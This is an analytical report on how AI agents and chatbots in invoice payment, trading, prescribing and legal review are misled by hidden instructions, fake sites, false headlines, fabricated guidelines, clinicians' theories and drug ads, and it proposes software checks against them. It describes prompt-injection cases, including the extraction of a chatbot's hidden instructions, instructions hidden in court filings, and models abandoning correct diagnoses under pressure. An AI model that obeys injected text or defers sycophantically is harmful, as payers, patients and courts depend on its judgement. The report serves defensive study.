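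In March 2026, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* classified hidden instructions that the team had found on real websites. Four of its examples concerned unauthorised transactions. In one, a page carried instructions meant to make an AI agent sign its user up for a paid subscription. Another site, which sold supposed military glasses at a false discount, tried 24 ways on one page to get its advertisement past an AI checker. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack succeeding against an advertisement checker in use. The findings are good evidence that people are attempting these attacks, but there is little in them to show how often the attempts succeed.

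Fake websites can mislead an AI system even if they contain no hidden instructions. Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer, went into administration in January 2026. The retailer Next bought the brand, and Russell & Bromley's separate website disappeared. Fraudsters set up copycat online shops to catch customers still looking for it. In June, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found some of these shops in ChatGPT's answers to shopping questions, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI.

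Here the false evidence misled an AI product in public use. No one has shown that the October emails did the same. The deception probably worked partly because the real site had closed, so a search for the shop no longer turned up the genuine address. ChatGPT only recommended the shops, but an agent with permission to buy shoes could also have paid them. RUSI does not report that any customer lost money after following a recommendation.

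### Confirmed losses

None of the cases above includes a confirmed loss caused by a misled AI system. *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), by Darktrace, another security vendor, put the number of confirmed victims of prompt injection at only a handful in May 2026. That count covers every kind of harm, so the number involving payments must be smaller still.

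OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes financial losses to the two campaigns that Zscaler found, but Zscaler reported payments only in its own test, which used no real funds. The database labels the entry's text as AI-generated. Anyone counting incidents should check the finder's report, because an error in a summary can make an attempt look like a loss.

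An AI agent that holds a cryptocurrency wallet can send money within seconds, and usually nobody can reverse the transfer. Losses are harder to attribute to agents here, because the public record shows which wallet paid but not whether a person or an AI agent decided to pay. The attacker's wallet in the first campaign Zscaler reported had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects that the attacker had used the wallet for earlier frauds. Those payments may have come from people. The lack of a confirmed loss in this case is no reason to think that agents with wallets are safe, and they may well have lost money in other cases.

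Losses could also go unreported for ordinary reasons. Companies seldom publicise that they paid a fraudster. An investigator who finds a false invoice may record the case as invoice fraud without asking whether an AI system approved it, and the payment will be logged as authorised. Still, if misled agents were already losing large sums, some of the security companies looking for such cases would probably have published one, since they sell protection against them. The evidence fits a real risk that has so far caused few losses, perhaps because few companies let AI agents pay new suppliers without a check.

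### Trading on false news

A trading agent makes a similar mistake when it sells shares because of a false report. Wang and Saxena ran the most detailed experiment on this. Before that, they examined 15 academic designs for trading agents based on language models. None of the papers describes both checking where a report came from and confirming it with another source before trading. None describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to respond. Seven teams released code, but none of it enforces a loss limit or a maximum holding outside the model.

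All seven releases are research designs that lack the software needed to place an order. A company that built a product from one would have to add that software and could add limits at the same time. Wang and Saxena's findings therefore show which controls the designers left out, but do not prove that commercial products lack them.

The researchers then gave each of three models a shareholding: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three sold everything after one fake headline. They did the same after real hoaxes, including a false press release from 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. The Emulex hoax also fooled human investors, so selling on false news is not unique to AI.

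Wang and Saxena simulated a market with agents that copied the models' decisions, to find out what happens when many agents react alike. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole holding in a single order and all the orders arrived at almost the same time. Even without false news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell made a simulated crash the size of the one in 2010 worse, deepening the drop from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent.

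The simulation also included the trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks after sharp price movements, but it was not triggered in any of the 300 runs with the fake headline. Freezing orders without consulting the model, combined with fixed loss limits, removed both effects. The size of the crashes depends on the simulated market, and real investors are more varied than 400 agents that sell everything at once. But the finding that all three models sold on an unconfirmed headline does not depend on the simulation.

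Requiring several models to agree before paying an invoice may add little protection, because their judgements may be too similar. The trading study cites research in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones for this reason. If models approving invoices are alike in the same way, a company would gain much more from phoning the supplier than from asking a second model.

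### How people fare against the same frauds

In business email compromise, criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier by email, or take over that person's real account, usually to obtain or redirect a payment. In 2024 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of about $2.8 billion in losses from this fraud. These large losses, from payments handled by people, are the baseline for comparing AI that pays invoices.

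Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated chief executives and asked accounts payable departments to pay nearly $50,000. The senders attached a fake invoice from the software company ServiceNow and a fake conversation about it. The emails resemble those that Sublime found in October, and Microsoft found signs that the senders had used AI to write the templates. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) dates the campaign to early August and reports that about 88 per cent of its targets were American. If one recipient in 100,000 paid, a million such emails would bring in about $500,000.

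Other frauds start from a real debt. Scholten (2025), in *$500K financial fraud built on BEC*, analysed an attempt to divert a $500,000 invoice payment, in which the attacker impersonated the supplier and added a realistic email conversation. Hardy (2026), in *Your attacker has an AI assistant too*, describes a more convincing case. The email comes from the managing director's own address, in his usual style, and mentions a real conversation. The invoice, supplier and amount are genuine, but the bank account is false, and nobody phones to check it.

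An AI system would have no special advantage against the fraud that Hardy describes, because everything it could read would support the payment. It might resist pressure better than a clerk, who may well hurry to get the company a 10 per cent discount. Warnings of dire consequences made little difference to the models in the medical experiment by Omar and colleagues, but that result may not hold for invoices.

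Comparing the billions lost by people with the near-absence of confirmed AI losses would also be misleading, because people approve far more payments and criminals have had decades to practise deceiving them. A useful comparison would involve sending the same mixture of genuine and false invoices to clerks and to an AI system, then counting the false invoices each paid and the genuine suppliers each left unpaid.

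### What speed and volume change

People pay invoices slowly, and the delay sometimes protects them from fraud. A fraudulent invoice that arrives on Monday may wait until Friday's payment run, and by then the fraud may have come to light because the real chief executive has returned from a trip or the real supplier has phoned about something else. An agent that approves and pays within a minute leaves no time for this to happen. It also works at night and at weekends, when nobody is watching and the bank's fraud team may be harder to reach.

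Speed also has benefits, because suppliers receive their money sooner and the company collects discounts for early payment. A company can keep much of this benefit by letting the system approve payments quickly but holding the ones that matter most, such as the first payment to a new account, which most suppliers can wait a day for.

Small frauds become worth attempting when they can be repeated against many AI agents. Few criminals would spend an hour deceiving a clerk for $3, but a website costs little to leave running. If 10,000 agents each paid $3 for the false licence, the website's owner would collect $30,000. Each victim would lose so little that many would never investigate. Companies' limits on single payments would not stop this fraud, because every payment is far below them. Companies need limits on total spending and on payments to new payees.

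Errors also become less independent when companies use the same model, because they may all accept the same fraudulent document. A fraudster who deceives one clerk still has to deceive the next, who may be more suspicious. The fraudster can also buy access to the model and practise in private, which is much harder to do with a company's clerks.

Software can apply the same check to every payment. A tired clerk may skip the phone call to confirm bank details, but a payment program can hold the money until someone records the call. An AI system with this compulsory check could easily be safer than a careful clerk who occasionally skips it, so a company should compare the whole process, including the checks, before and after automation.

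### Confirming changed bank details

Changes to a supplier's bank details need their own check because one fraudulent change can redirect every later payment to that supplier. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* reports that, according to Australia's cyber security agency, criminals often target small companies because these companies handle payment approvals and account changes by email and on trust, without independent verification. Trent recommends keeping both these changes and the release of payments under human control, with a call back to the supplier.

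When a request to change a supplier's bank account arrives, the company should keep the old account on file and hold any payment that depends on the change. An employee then phones a known contact at the supplier on a number the company had before the request, because a fraudster could have put their own number in the email. Asking the contact to read out the new account number is better than reading it to them and asking if it is right, because a busy person may simply say yes.

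Fraudsters can prepare for the call by first asking the company to update the supplier's phone number, so the company needs to confirm a new number through the old one. In some countries, banks also compare the payee's name with the name on the account. This catches many wrong accounts but can miss one that a criminal opened in a similar name. Neither check helps if a dishonest employee of the supplier answers the phone.

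An AI agent can notice the request, find the old number and prepare a form for the caller. It should not be able to decide that the call has taken place, because a fraudster can write "confirmed by phone" in an email. The payment software should require the caller to record the result under their own login, in a field the agent cannot edit.

### Matching invoice, order and receipt

Confirming the account does not show whether the company owes the money. To check that, accountants use three-way matching, which compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. If the company ordered 40 laptops at $1,000 each but the warehouse counted only 38, the supplier can claim $38,000, and an invoice for $40,000 fails the match. So does one that charges $1,100 for each laptop. If the supplier sends the same invoice again, the software should find that the company has already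 paid for that delivery.

A language model may extract the figures from the invoice, but ordinary software should compare them with order and delivery records that the model cannot change. Then no wording in the invoice can make the software accept 38 as 40. If the model misreads a figure, the match will usually fail and a person will review the invoice.

Companies need both matching and a phone call about the bank account, even though each check looks thorough when used alone. Matching would not stop the fraud in Hardy's example, because the order, delivery and amount were all genuine. The phone call would not reveal that two laptops were missing.

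Most companies also allow small differences, so that a few dollars of postage do not hold up a payment. With a 2 per cent tolerance, a supplier could add $800 to the $40,000 invoice and it would still pass the match. A supplier who discovered this could do it every month, so the company should add up the differences for each supplier as well as check each one.

Services are harder to match than goods because there is no warehouse count to check them against. If a consultant bills for 30 hours, the manager who received the work has to confirm the hours, because the consultant's own timesheet is not enough. Small online purchases, such as the $3 licence, often have no purchase order, so the company can restrict the agent to approved sellers and give it a small monthly budget.

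## AI in diagnosis and prescribing

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system run by Doctronic, a New York health company. The state waived some of its rules to allow the trial. That same month, a security firm misled the company's public chatbot into tripling the standard dose of a powerful opioid.

### Utah's prescription pilot

*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an AI system that renews prescriptions for patients in Utah. The patient confirms that she lives in the state, picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4. The system then looks up her earlier prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a local pharmacy. Otherwise, it refers her to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and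 the list excludes controlled drugs such as opioids.

The system gains authority in stages within each class of drugs. At first it can only recommend renewals, and Doctronic's own doctors check the first 250 before the orders go out. They check the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on, the system can approve renewals on its own unless its rules call for a clinician.

In April, Utah's medical licensing board demanded the immediate shutdown of a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions, warning that automated renewals bypass clinical safeguards, but state officials kept it running (Medical Economics, *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?*, 2026). In October, the state also authorised an AI system to issue initial prescriptions for acne. Doctors must still review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

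### What the Mindgard test showed

Mindgard, a London firm that sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems, tested Doctronic's public chatbot soon after the pilot began. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* reports that the researchers got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, then gave it false announcements from an invented medical authority. The chatbot accepted them and stated that the standard dose of OxyContin was 30 milligrams every 12 hours, three times the usual level for most adults. It also reclassified methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment.

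According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, Mindgard contacted the company's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later that the issue was resolved. Mindgard replied on 27 January that the flaws remained, and the company closed the ticket again.

Matt Pavelle, who co-leads Doctronic, replied that a researcher can persuade a chatbot to say almost anything, but "that text doesn't authorize a prescription". He told MedCity News that the renewal system is built differently from the chatbot Mindgard tested. It takes the drug from the patient's records, checks the dose against outside databases and rejects anything that isn't on its list of permitted drugs, which never includes controlled drugs such as OxyContin.

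If that description is accurate, Pavelle is right about the OxyContin dose, because a false sentence in the conversation cannot reach the pharmacy when ordinary software takes the drug and the dose from a pharmacy record. But the description comes from the company, and Mindgard did not test the renewal system. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. The test did show that false guidance could steer the public chatbot's answers. This matters even if the renewal system is separate, because patients may act on those answers, and a doctor elsewhere in the country may read a summary that the chatbot wrote after such a conversation.

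A more useful test of the pilot would involve a routine drug, such as blood pressure tablets. A patient who wants a quick renewal has a reason to play down her dizziness, and another may not know that her kidneys have got worse. The drug is on the list and the dose hasn't changed, so the two safeguards that stop OxyContin wouldn't catch either problem.

### The pilot's results so far

The system received 2,317 requests from January to September 2026 and completed fewer than 600, according to data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and Nonalgorithmic reports. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, and in each case both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. Doctronic says that the system agreed with doctors 97 per cent of the time and caused no adverse events. The state has only begun to check these claims, using ten volunteer clinicians.

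A low completion rate may be a good sign, if the system sent doubtful requests to doctors. It may also mean that patients gave up or asked for drugs that weren't on the list.

The results show little about how the system performs alone. Deseret News (2026) counts nine classes of drugs, each with its own threshold of 250 renewals. The system has completed fewer than 600 renewals in total, so it can have passed the threshold in two classes at most. A doctor therefore probably saw most of the renewals before they went out and could stop the worst errors. Even 600 unsupervised renewals without an adverse event would be weak evidence. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the true rate of adverse events could still be as high as three in 600, or one in 200, which would mean a lot of harm in a service that renewed prescriptions for a whole state.

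### Fabricated guidelines in a controlled study

Mindgard's demonstration can't show how often such an attack works, but Lee and colleagues measured this in their main study. They wrote 12 conversations between a patient and a chatbot and ran each three times on three models, with and without an attack. In the attacked conversations, software added misleading text to the patient's third message. Some of this text used the patient's own details to make a poor treatment seem reasonable. For the most dangerous treatments, the text cited invented guidelines and research reviews.

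The 94.4 per cent success rate often quoted for the study's 216 dialogues applies only to the 108 that contained an attack. The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of those, compared with 4 of the 108 without an attack. When the patient then asked whether the treatment was safe, the model still recommended it in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues. Patients therefore can't rely on a sensible follow-up question to expose the error.

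These rates are probably much too high for today's best models. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, small, cheap models that were already old when the study appeared in December 2025. The first two failed every time. Claude 3 Haiku resisted the attack in 6 of 36 conversations and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. The follow-up with larger models relied on a tampered browser, so it was closer to a hack. In the broader tests described earlier, indirect attacks on recent models succeeded in only a few per cent of attempts, though few of those tests concerned medicine.

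The conversations also included no clinician or drug database. A clinic would take a serious risk if it let one of these small models recommend treatment without that support, but not if it used the model to draft questions for a nurse.

### When a doctor's own theory steers the answer

Doctors who want a second opinion often give their own first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), by Lopez, Everett and colleagues, measures how this affects an AI model's answer. The researchers took 61 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine, which publishes difficult cases with the specialists' reasoning, and cut each record off before the reasoning began. They then asked eight models, run at various settings for a total of 21 configurations, to list likely diagnoses and next steps.

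Each configuration answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions. In the first, it received only the case. In the second, it also received the specialists' next steps and their list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one. In the third, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with mistakes that an inexperienced doctor might make, such as an unnecessary invasive test. Whenever the model received a doctor's opinion, the researchers instructed it to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the doctor.

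Misleading reasoning lowered the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. Correct reasoning raised the share by 20.4 points, and the gain was significant in all 21.

On those averages, sharing the doctor's opinion with the AI would make the right diagnosis more likely to appear as long as the doctor was right more than about a fifth of the time. But this gain comes in cases where the doctor has already listed the right diagnosis, and some of it is the AI copying the doctor. When the doctor has missed the diagnosis, sharing the opinion makes the right one less likely to appear, and that is when a second opinion is most valuable.

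#### How the researchers measured content steering

A doctor and a model will sometimes agree by coincidence. To separate this from content steering, Lopez and colleagues compared how many of the doctor's items the model listed with and without being shown them. The share of answers containing at least three of the specialists' diagnoses was 65.8 per cent without them and 93.5 per cent with them. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3 to 53.8 per cent. The researchers also tested GPT-4o with opinions that practising clinicians had written about six other cases, and the share of answers with at least three diagnoses in common rose from 8.3 to 79.4 per cent.

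Content steering is harder to notice than open flattery, because a doctor who sees pneumonia at the top of a list of possible diagnoses cannot tell whether the model would have put it there without being steered.

#### Differences between models

In another experiment, a simulated doctor argued with the model after it had chosen a diagnosis. The doctor argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if it was right. "Reasoning" in the table means the model works through a problem in intermediate text before it answers.

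| Model | Change in including the right diagnosis after misleading reasoning | Wrong at first, then accepted the right diagnosis | Right at first, then accepted a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 points | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 80B without reasoning | −11.7 points | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | −10.4 points | 86.4% | 45.7% |
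| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | −3.9 points | 11.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 points | 26–28% | 6–7% |

An ideal model would score high in the third column and low in the fourth, but none of these models did. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in response to almost any argument. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely abandoned a right diagnosis, but it also rejected about three out of four valid corrections. A hospital could still use such a model for a separate second opinion, as long as nobody relied on being able to correct its mistakes by arguing with it.

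Extra reasoning didn't help every family of models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points to misleading reasoning, with no clear pattern across its settings, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing at either setting. Whether the doctor gave reasons also had opposite effects on two of the models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a right diagnosis in 45.7 per cent of cases when the doctor gave reasons and in 16.5 per cent when the doctor only asserted the alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 42.9 per cent of cases when the doctor gave reasons and in 73.9 per cent when the doctor gave none. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones. Because the results varied so much, a hospital has good reason to test the model and settings it plans to use.

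The models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians had rated each misleading next step by the harm it could cause. GPT-4o repeated 77.8 per cent of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 11.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro at its higher setting. Gemini 3 Pro would probably have proposed some of the harmful steps without being misled, because its overlap with them barely rose after it had read them.

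#### What reduced the steering

GPT-5 without its reasoning mode included the right diagnosis in 75.5 per cent of answers when it saw the case alone, but in 65.1 per cent when it also saw a doctor's misleading reasoning. Adding a sentence in which the doctor admitted to being unsure closed that gap and kept the benefit of correct reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash also recovered fully with the added sentence, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered most of what it had lost. Telling the model that its user was inexperienced had a similar effect. However, neither method reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps.

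A majority vote kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of a model's 20 runs. Averaged over all the configurations, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through from 32.1 to 5.3 per cent. The vote also threw out about a fifth of the specialists' helpful steps, and it requires paying for 20 answers instead of one. It removes occasional errors but helps much less when a model makes the same mistake nearly every time. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6 per cent of the potentially fatal steps after the vote.

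The simplest remedy, which Lopez and colleagues recommend for the more compliant models, is for doctors to ask the model before telling it anything about their own theory. Its first answer then can't echo the doctor's opinion. Software can enforce this order by hiding the field for the doctor's view until the model has answered.

The study probably understates the problem in one respect, because some models may have been trained on these published cases, which would have helped them keep the right diagnosis. However, the results may not carry over to clinical practice, because the simulated doctors wrote short, polished arguments and real notes are messier. The researchers also did not measure whether a steered answer changed what doctors did.

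### Drug advertisements

Openly commercial text can also steer a model. *Ad-verse Effects*, a paper from Mount Sinai published in The Lancet Digital Health on 11 November 2026, tested 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. The researchers gave the models each case on its own, then with a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement placed just before it. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the models chose the advertised drug in 35 per cent of answers without the advertisement and 47.6 per cent with it. In four cases, the models never chose the drug without the advertisement but always chose it when the advertisement was present.

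The comparison is unusually well controlled because only the advertisement changed. The team analysed 258,559 answers. In a subset of free-text answers, only 29.9 per cent mentioned the advertisement.

Whether these models were misled depends on what the organisation wanted. The advertisements often shifted recommendations between clinically appropriate drugs, and did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs, so patients might not be harmed. But if a clinic's policy is to prescribe the cheapest suitable drug, and the advertised one costs $500 more per patient each year, the shift matters financially. Among 1,000 patients with the condition, a shift of 12.6 percentage points would give 126 of them the more expensive drug and add $63,000 a year in drug costs. A doctor reviewing these prescriptions one at a time would find nothing wrong with them.

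The researchers advise health systems to keep promotional material separate from clinical advice. This is easy when a hospital controls everything the model reads, but harder when the model searches the web and may retrieve a manufacturer's page about its own drug. The study did not test such pages, but they may well have a similar effect.

### How often models err when nobody misleads them

A model may give harmful advice even when it has read nothing misleading. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often this happens, using 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. The researchers used these ratings to grade 20 recent language models and four clinical products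 that search the medical literature before answering.

The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. The products that search the literature did best. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. The researchers calculated that doing nothing for any patient could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. Every model did better than that, which matters where patients would otherwise wait several months for a specialist.

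These percentages are rates of potential harm, assuming that someone follows the advice exactly and adds nothing. The grading was also strict, and an action that the answer implied but did not state often counted as an omission. A competent doctor would fill in many of the gaps. In a trial with 101 American doctors, those with access to AI wrote better plans than those without it, but they often left out good suggestions that the model had made.

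One part of the study tested whether irrelevant details could mislead the models. Specialists chose extra details for each case, such as an item of medical history, that should not have changed the advice. Every model did worse on the altered cases, even though the added details contained no lies or hidden instructions.

A rough calculation puts deliberate attacks in proportion. Suppose a hospital's system answers 10,000 questions a year and gives advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9 per cent of cases, the lowest rate in the study, or 290 answers. If planted instructions in ten of the 10,000 files all worked, the total would rise to about 300. Most hospitals should therefore worry more about ordinary omissions than about attackers. Doctors' mistaken theories also deserve more attention than attacks, because they are far more common. Attacks matter more for drugs that people want to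 misuse or sell, since someone then has a reason to keep trying.

Wu and colleagues also found that having a second model review the first one's advice could reduce harm, particularly when the models came from different companies and a strong one made the final decision. This is more encouraging than the trading study, in which different models sold in response to the same false headline. But nobody was trying to deceive the models in these medical cases, and two models that make different mistakes on a genuine file may still both be misled by the same forged letter.

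### Checks peculiar to medicine

Prescribing is easier to check than many other uses of AI because much of the knowledge needed to catch a dangerous order is already in databases that ordinary software can consult. Four checks are particularly useful: a restricted drug list, dose limits, a contraindication lookup and comparison with the source record.

#### A restricted drug list

A restricted list is the most robust of these, because the software only has to check whether a drug's name is on the list, and nothing in the conversation can add a drug such as oxycodone to it. In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) says that Doctronic's list excludes controlled drugs, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Clinical experts working with the state also had several riskier drugs removed before the launch.

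Despite the exclusion for laboratory monitoring, Nonalgorithmic points out, the list includes levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, both of which need blood tests for safe use. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and requiring recent laboratory results for several drugs that would stay on the list. A clinic that draws up such a list should expect to revise it, and should let only its pharmacists do so.

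#### Dose limits

For a renewal, the best limit is the previous dose. If the new order differs, the software stops it and a clinician decides whether to approve it. A first prescription has no previous dose, so the software needs a maximum from a drug database. Checking against that maximum would catch a tripled opioid dose, whatever guidance the model had followed.

A single maximum dose for everyone is too crude, though. A dose of metformin that suits most people with diabetes may be too high for someone whose kidneys are failing. The software should work out the limit from the kidney function, weight and age in the patient's record. If it takes those numbers from the model's summary of a conversation, anything that misleads the model can also change the limit.

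#### Contraindication lookup

A contraindication is a reason not to give a particular patient a particular drug, such as pregnancy in the case of thalidomide. Software can check for contraindications by comparing the proposed drug with the patient's conditions, allergies and other medicines. This check would have stopped some of the worst recommendations in the study by Lee and colleagues, including the opioid meperidine for a patient taking an antidepressant that reacts dangerously with it. Doctronic says its system checks for interactions in real time using First Databank, a commercial drug database.

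The lookup will miss a conflict if the record is incomplete, for example if nobody has recorded a pregnancy. Asking the patient directly can fill the gap, but the answer should go straight from a form into the lookup. A language model that fills in the field from a long conversation could get it wrong, or a hidden instruction could lead it to write "not pregnant".

#### Comparison with the source record

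Doctronic's system confirms earlier prescriptions through a pharmacy database, which shows what pharmacies have dispensed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that such a database lacks the blood tests, blood pressure readings and discharge summaries that a full medical record may contain. For example, a hospital may have stopped a drug last week while the old prescription still looks active. Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see", as quoted by Nonalgorithmic.

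The office considered requiring patients to either give access to their full record or attend a free video appointment. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to do one of these and record the reasons of any who refuse. By one estimate, 22.1 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude the people the service might help most. Conventional renewals are often no better informed, since a busy clinician may approve a queue of them with little review, and Utah's pharmacists can already give emergency refills without asking a doctor.

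This is a fair reply to critics who compare the system with an ideal doctor. But the office also concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. A reasonable compromise is to require the record only where something in it could change the decision. The memorandum partly does this for blood thinners such as apixaban. Before each renewal, the system would ask about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the request to a doctor. The patient would also have to see a doctor at about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file.

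Rules of this kind can also catch omissions, which the other checks mostly miss. A drug list or a dose limit applies only to what the model has proposed, whereas a rule that blocks the renewal until a blood test is on file works even when nobody has ordered the test.

Diagnosis is harder to check in this way, because no database holds the right answer for a patient who is still undergoing tests. Software can at least confirm that the symptoms and results in the model's summary match the original notes. It can also save the model's answer before the doctor enters an opinion, then show the doctor what changed afterwards. If the model drops a serious diagnosis without any new test result, the doctor has good reason to reconsider that diagnosis.

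## AI in legal research, drafting and court review

In a lawsuit, an opponent writes part of what an AI system reads. Each side sends the other its filings and often thousands of documents, and a law firm may use a language model to summarise them all. Unlike a supplier, who risks losing a customer by submitting a false invoice, a litigant has no such relationship to protect and may gain or lose a great deal of money depending on how the other side reads a document.

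Legal briefs are often one-sided without being improper. A lawyer will quote the helpful half of a precedent and leave the rest for the other side to point out, and courts tolerate this because the opponent can reply. A model that summarises only one side's brief will probably repeat its slant, so a court that uses such summaries should give the model both briefs. This doesn't protect against an instruction hidden in one of the briefs, because the opponent can't answer text they haven't seen.

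The effects of a signed filing are also hard to undo. A lawyer can withdraw a brief that relies on an invented case, but by then the opponent may have spent $20,000 answering it, and the judge will read the lawyer's next brief with more suspicion. If the deadline has passed, the court may refuse a replacement. The lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its contents, even if software wrote them.

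### Hidden text in a Connecticut lawsuit

In October 2025, Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in a Connecticut court, alleging privacy violations, discrimination and several other wrongs. He asked for a default, which is a ruling against a defendant who has failed to respond as the rules require, but the chief clerk refused. On 24 July 2026 Elliott filed another motion for default. It contained instructions, invisible to people, for any AI model reading the motion to agree with it and help reverse the clerk's decision.

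A person found the hidden text because the pages had more white space than Elliott's other filings. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, credits someone working for the court. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, report that the judge, Walter Spader Jr., noticed the gaps while reviewing the case on paper.

The court ordered Elliott to explain why it should not punish him. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that his reply contained more hidden text, this time mostly nonsense. On the morning of the hearing he filed two more documents, one with a hidden greeting and the other with a hidden link to a video.

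#### The judge's reasoning

Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings or decide cases, so Elliott's instruction could not have influenced the ruling. Spader still took it seriously. Lawyers and others involved in a case may use AI to analyse the same documents (LawFuel, *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?*, 2026).

Spader objected mainly to the secrecy. He wrote that a filing is addressed to both the court and the opponent, and that the legal system depends on the premise that "what is said to influence a decision is said openly". He compared the hidden text to a party arranging for an automated agent to secretly contact a juror during a trial. He did not object to litigants using AI, and praised it for helping people who cannot afford a lawyer present a readable case to the court.

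The comparison with a juror fits courts that use AI to summarise briefs, though it may seem exaggerated here, since no machine in the courthouse would read the message. A year earlier, the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned that hidden text could bias such a summary or distort a check on whether a filing follows the rules. Some lawyers then tried hidden text on several models, and Techdirt reports that some models flagged it and others did not.

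#### The "audit" defence

Elliott said he was auditing the court's AI systems. He told Koebler that only two outcomes were possible: if the court used no AI, nobody would ever discover the instruction, and if it did use AI, the system would encounter the instruction and so confirm that it existed.

Neither of these happened, since the court used no AI and a person found the text anyway. Elliott also did not account for the defendant's lawyers, whose software might have read the motion. The audit would have been poor even if the court had used AI, because a system that obeyed the instruction would have produced a summary favourable to Elliott, which would look much like a summary of a strong motion. Someone who wanted to know whether a court used AI could have asked it, or arranged a test with its staff that did not favour one side.

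On 6 August, Spader revoked Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now deliver documents on paper or in person. Bush and Gray believe this is the first American decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court. The penalty is mild, and it also happens to remove the danger, because if the court scans a printed page, software can read only what the printer put on it.

### Hidden text in Brazilian courts

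Brazilian courts use AI to read filings. One tool, Galileu, helps labour courts review documents and prepare drafts. A regional labour court developed it, and the council that oversees the labour courts has since made it available nationally.

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, Brazil, ruled on a claim by a man who said he had worked for three years without formal registration. His lawyers had hidden an instruction in the initial petition for any AI reading it to contest the petition only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, regardless of the AI's other instructions. Judge Luiz Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior fined the two lawyers about R$84,250, or 10 per cent of the value of the claim, and reported them to the bar association. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* puts the fine at $16,000.

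#### Whose AI was the target?

The wording suggests that the text was aimed at the opponent's AI, because contesting a petition and challenging its documents are the defendant's job, and a court has no reason to do either. Yet Tom's Hardware presents the case as an attempt to manipulate the court's tool. According to Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon*, the judge also treated the text as an attack on the court, finding that the lawyers had deliberately tried to subvert its work.

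Two Brazilian commentaries, Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* and Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), interpret the instruction more broadly, as addressed to any AI used in the case. Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the Mato Grosso state bar association, includes the defendant, the defendant's lawyer and the court among the possible users.

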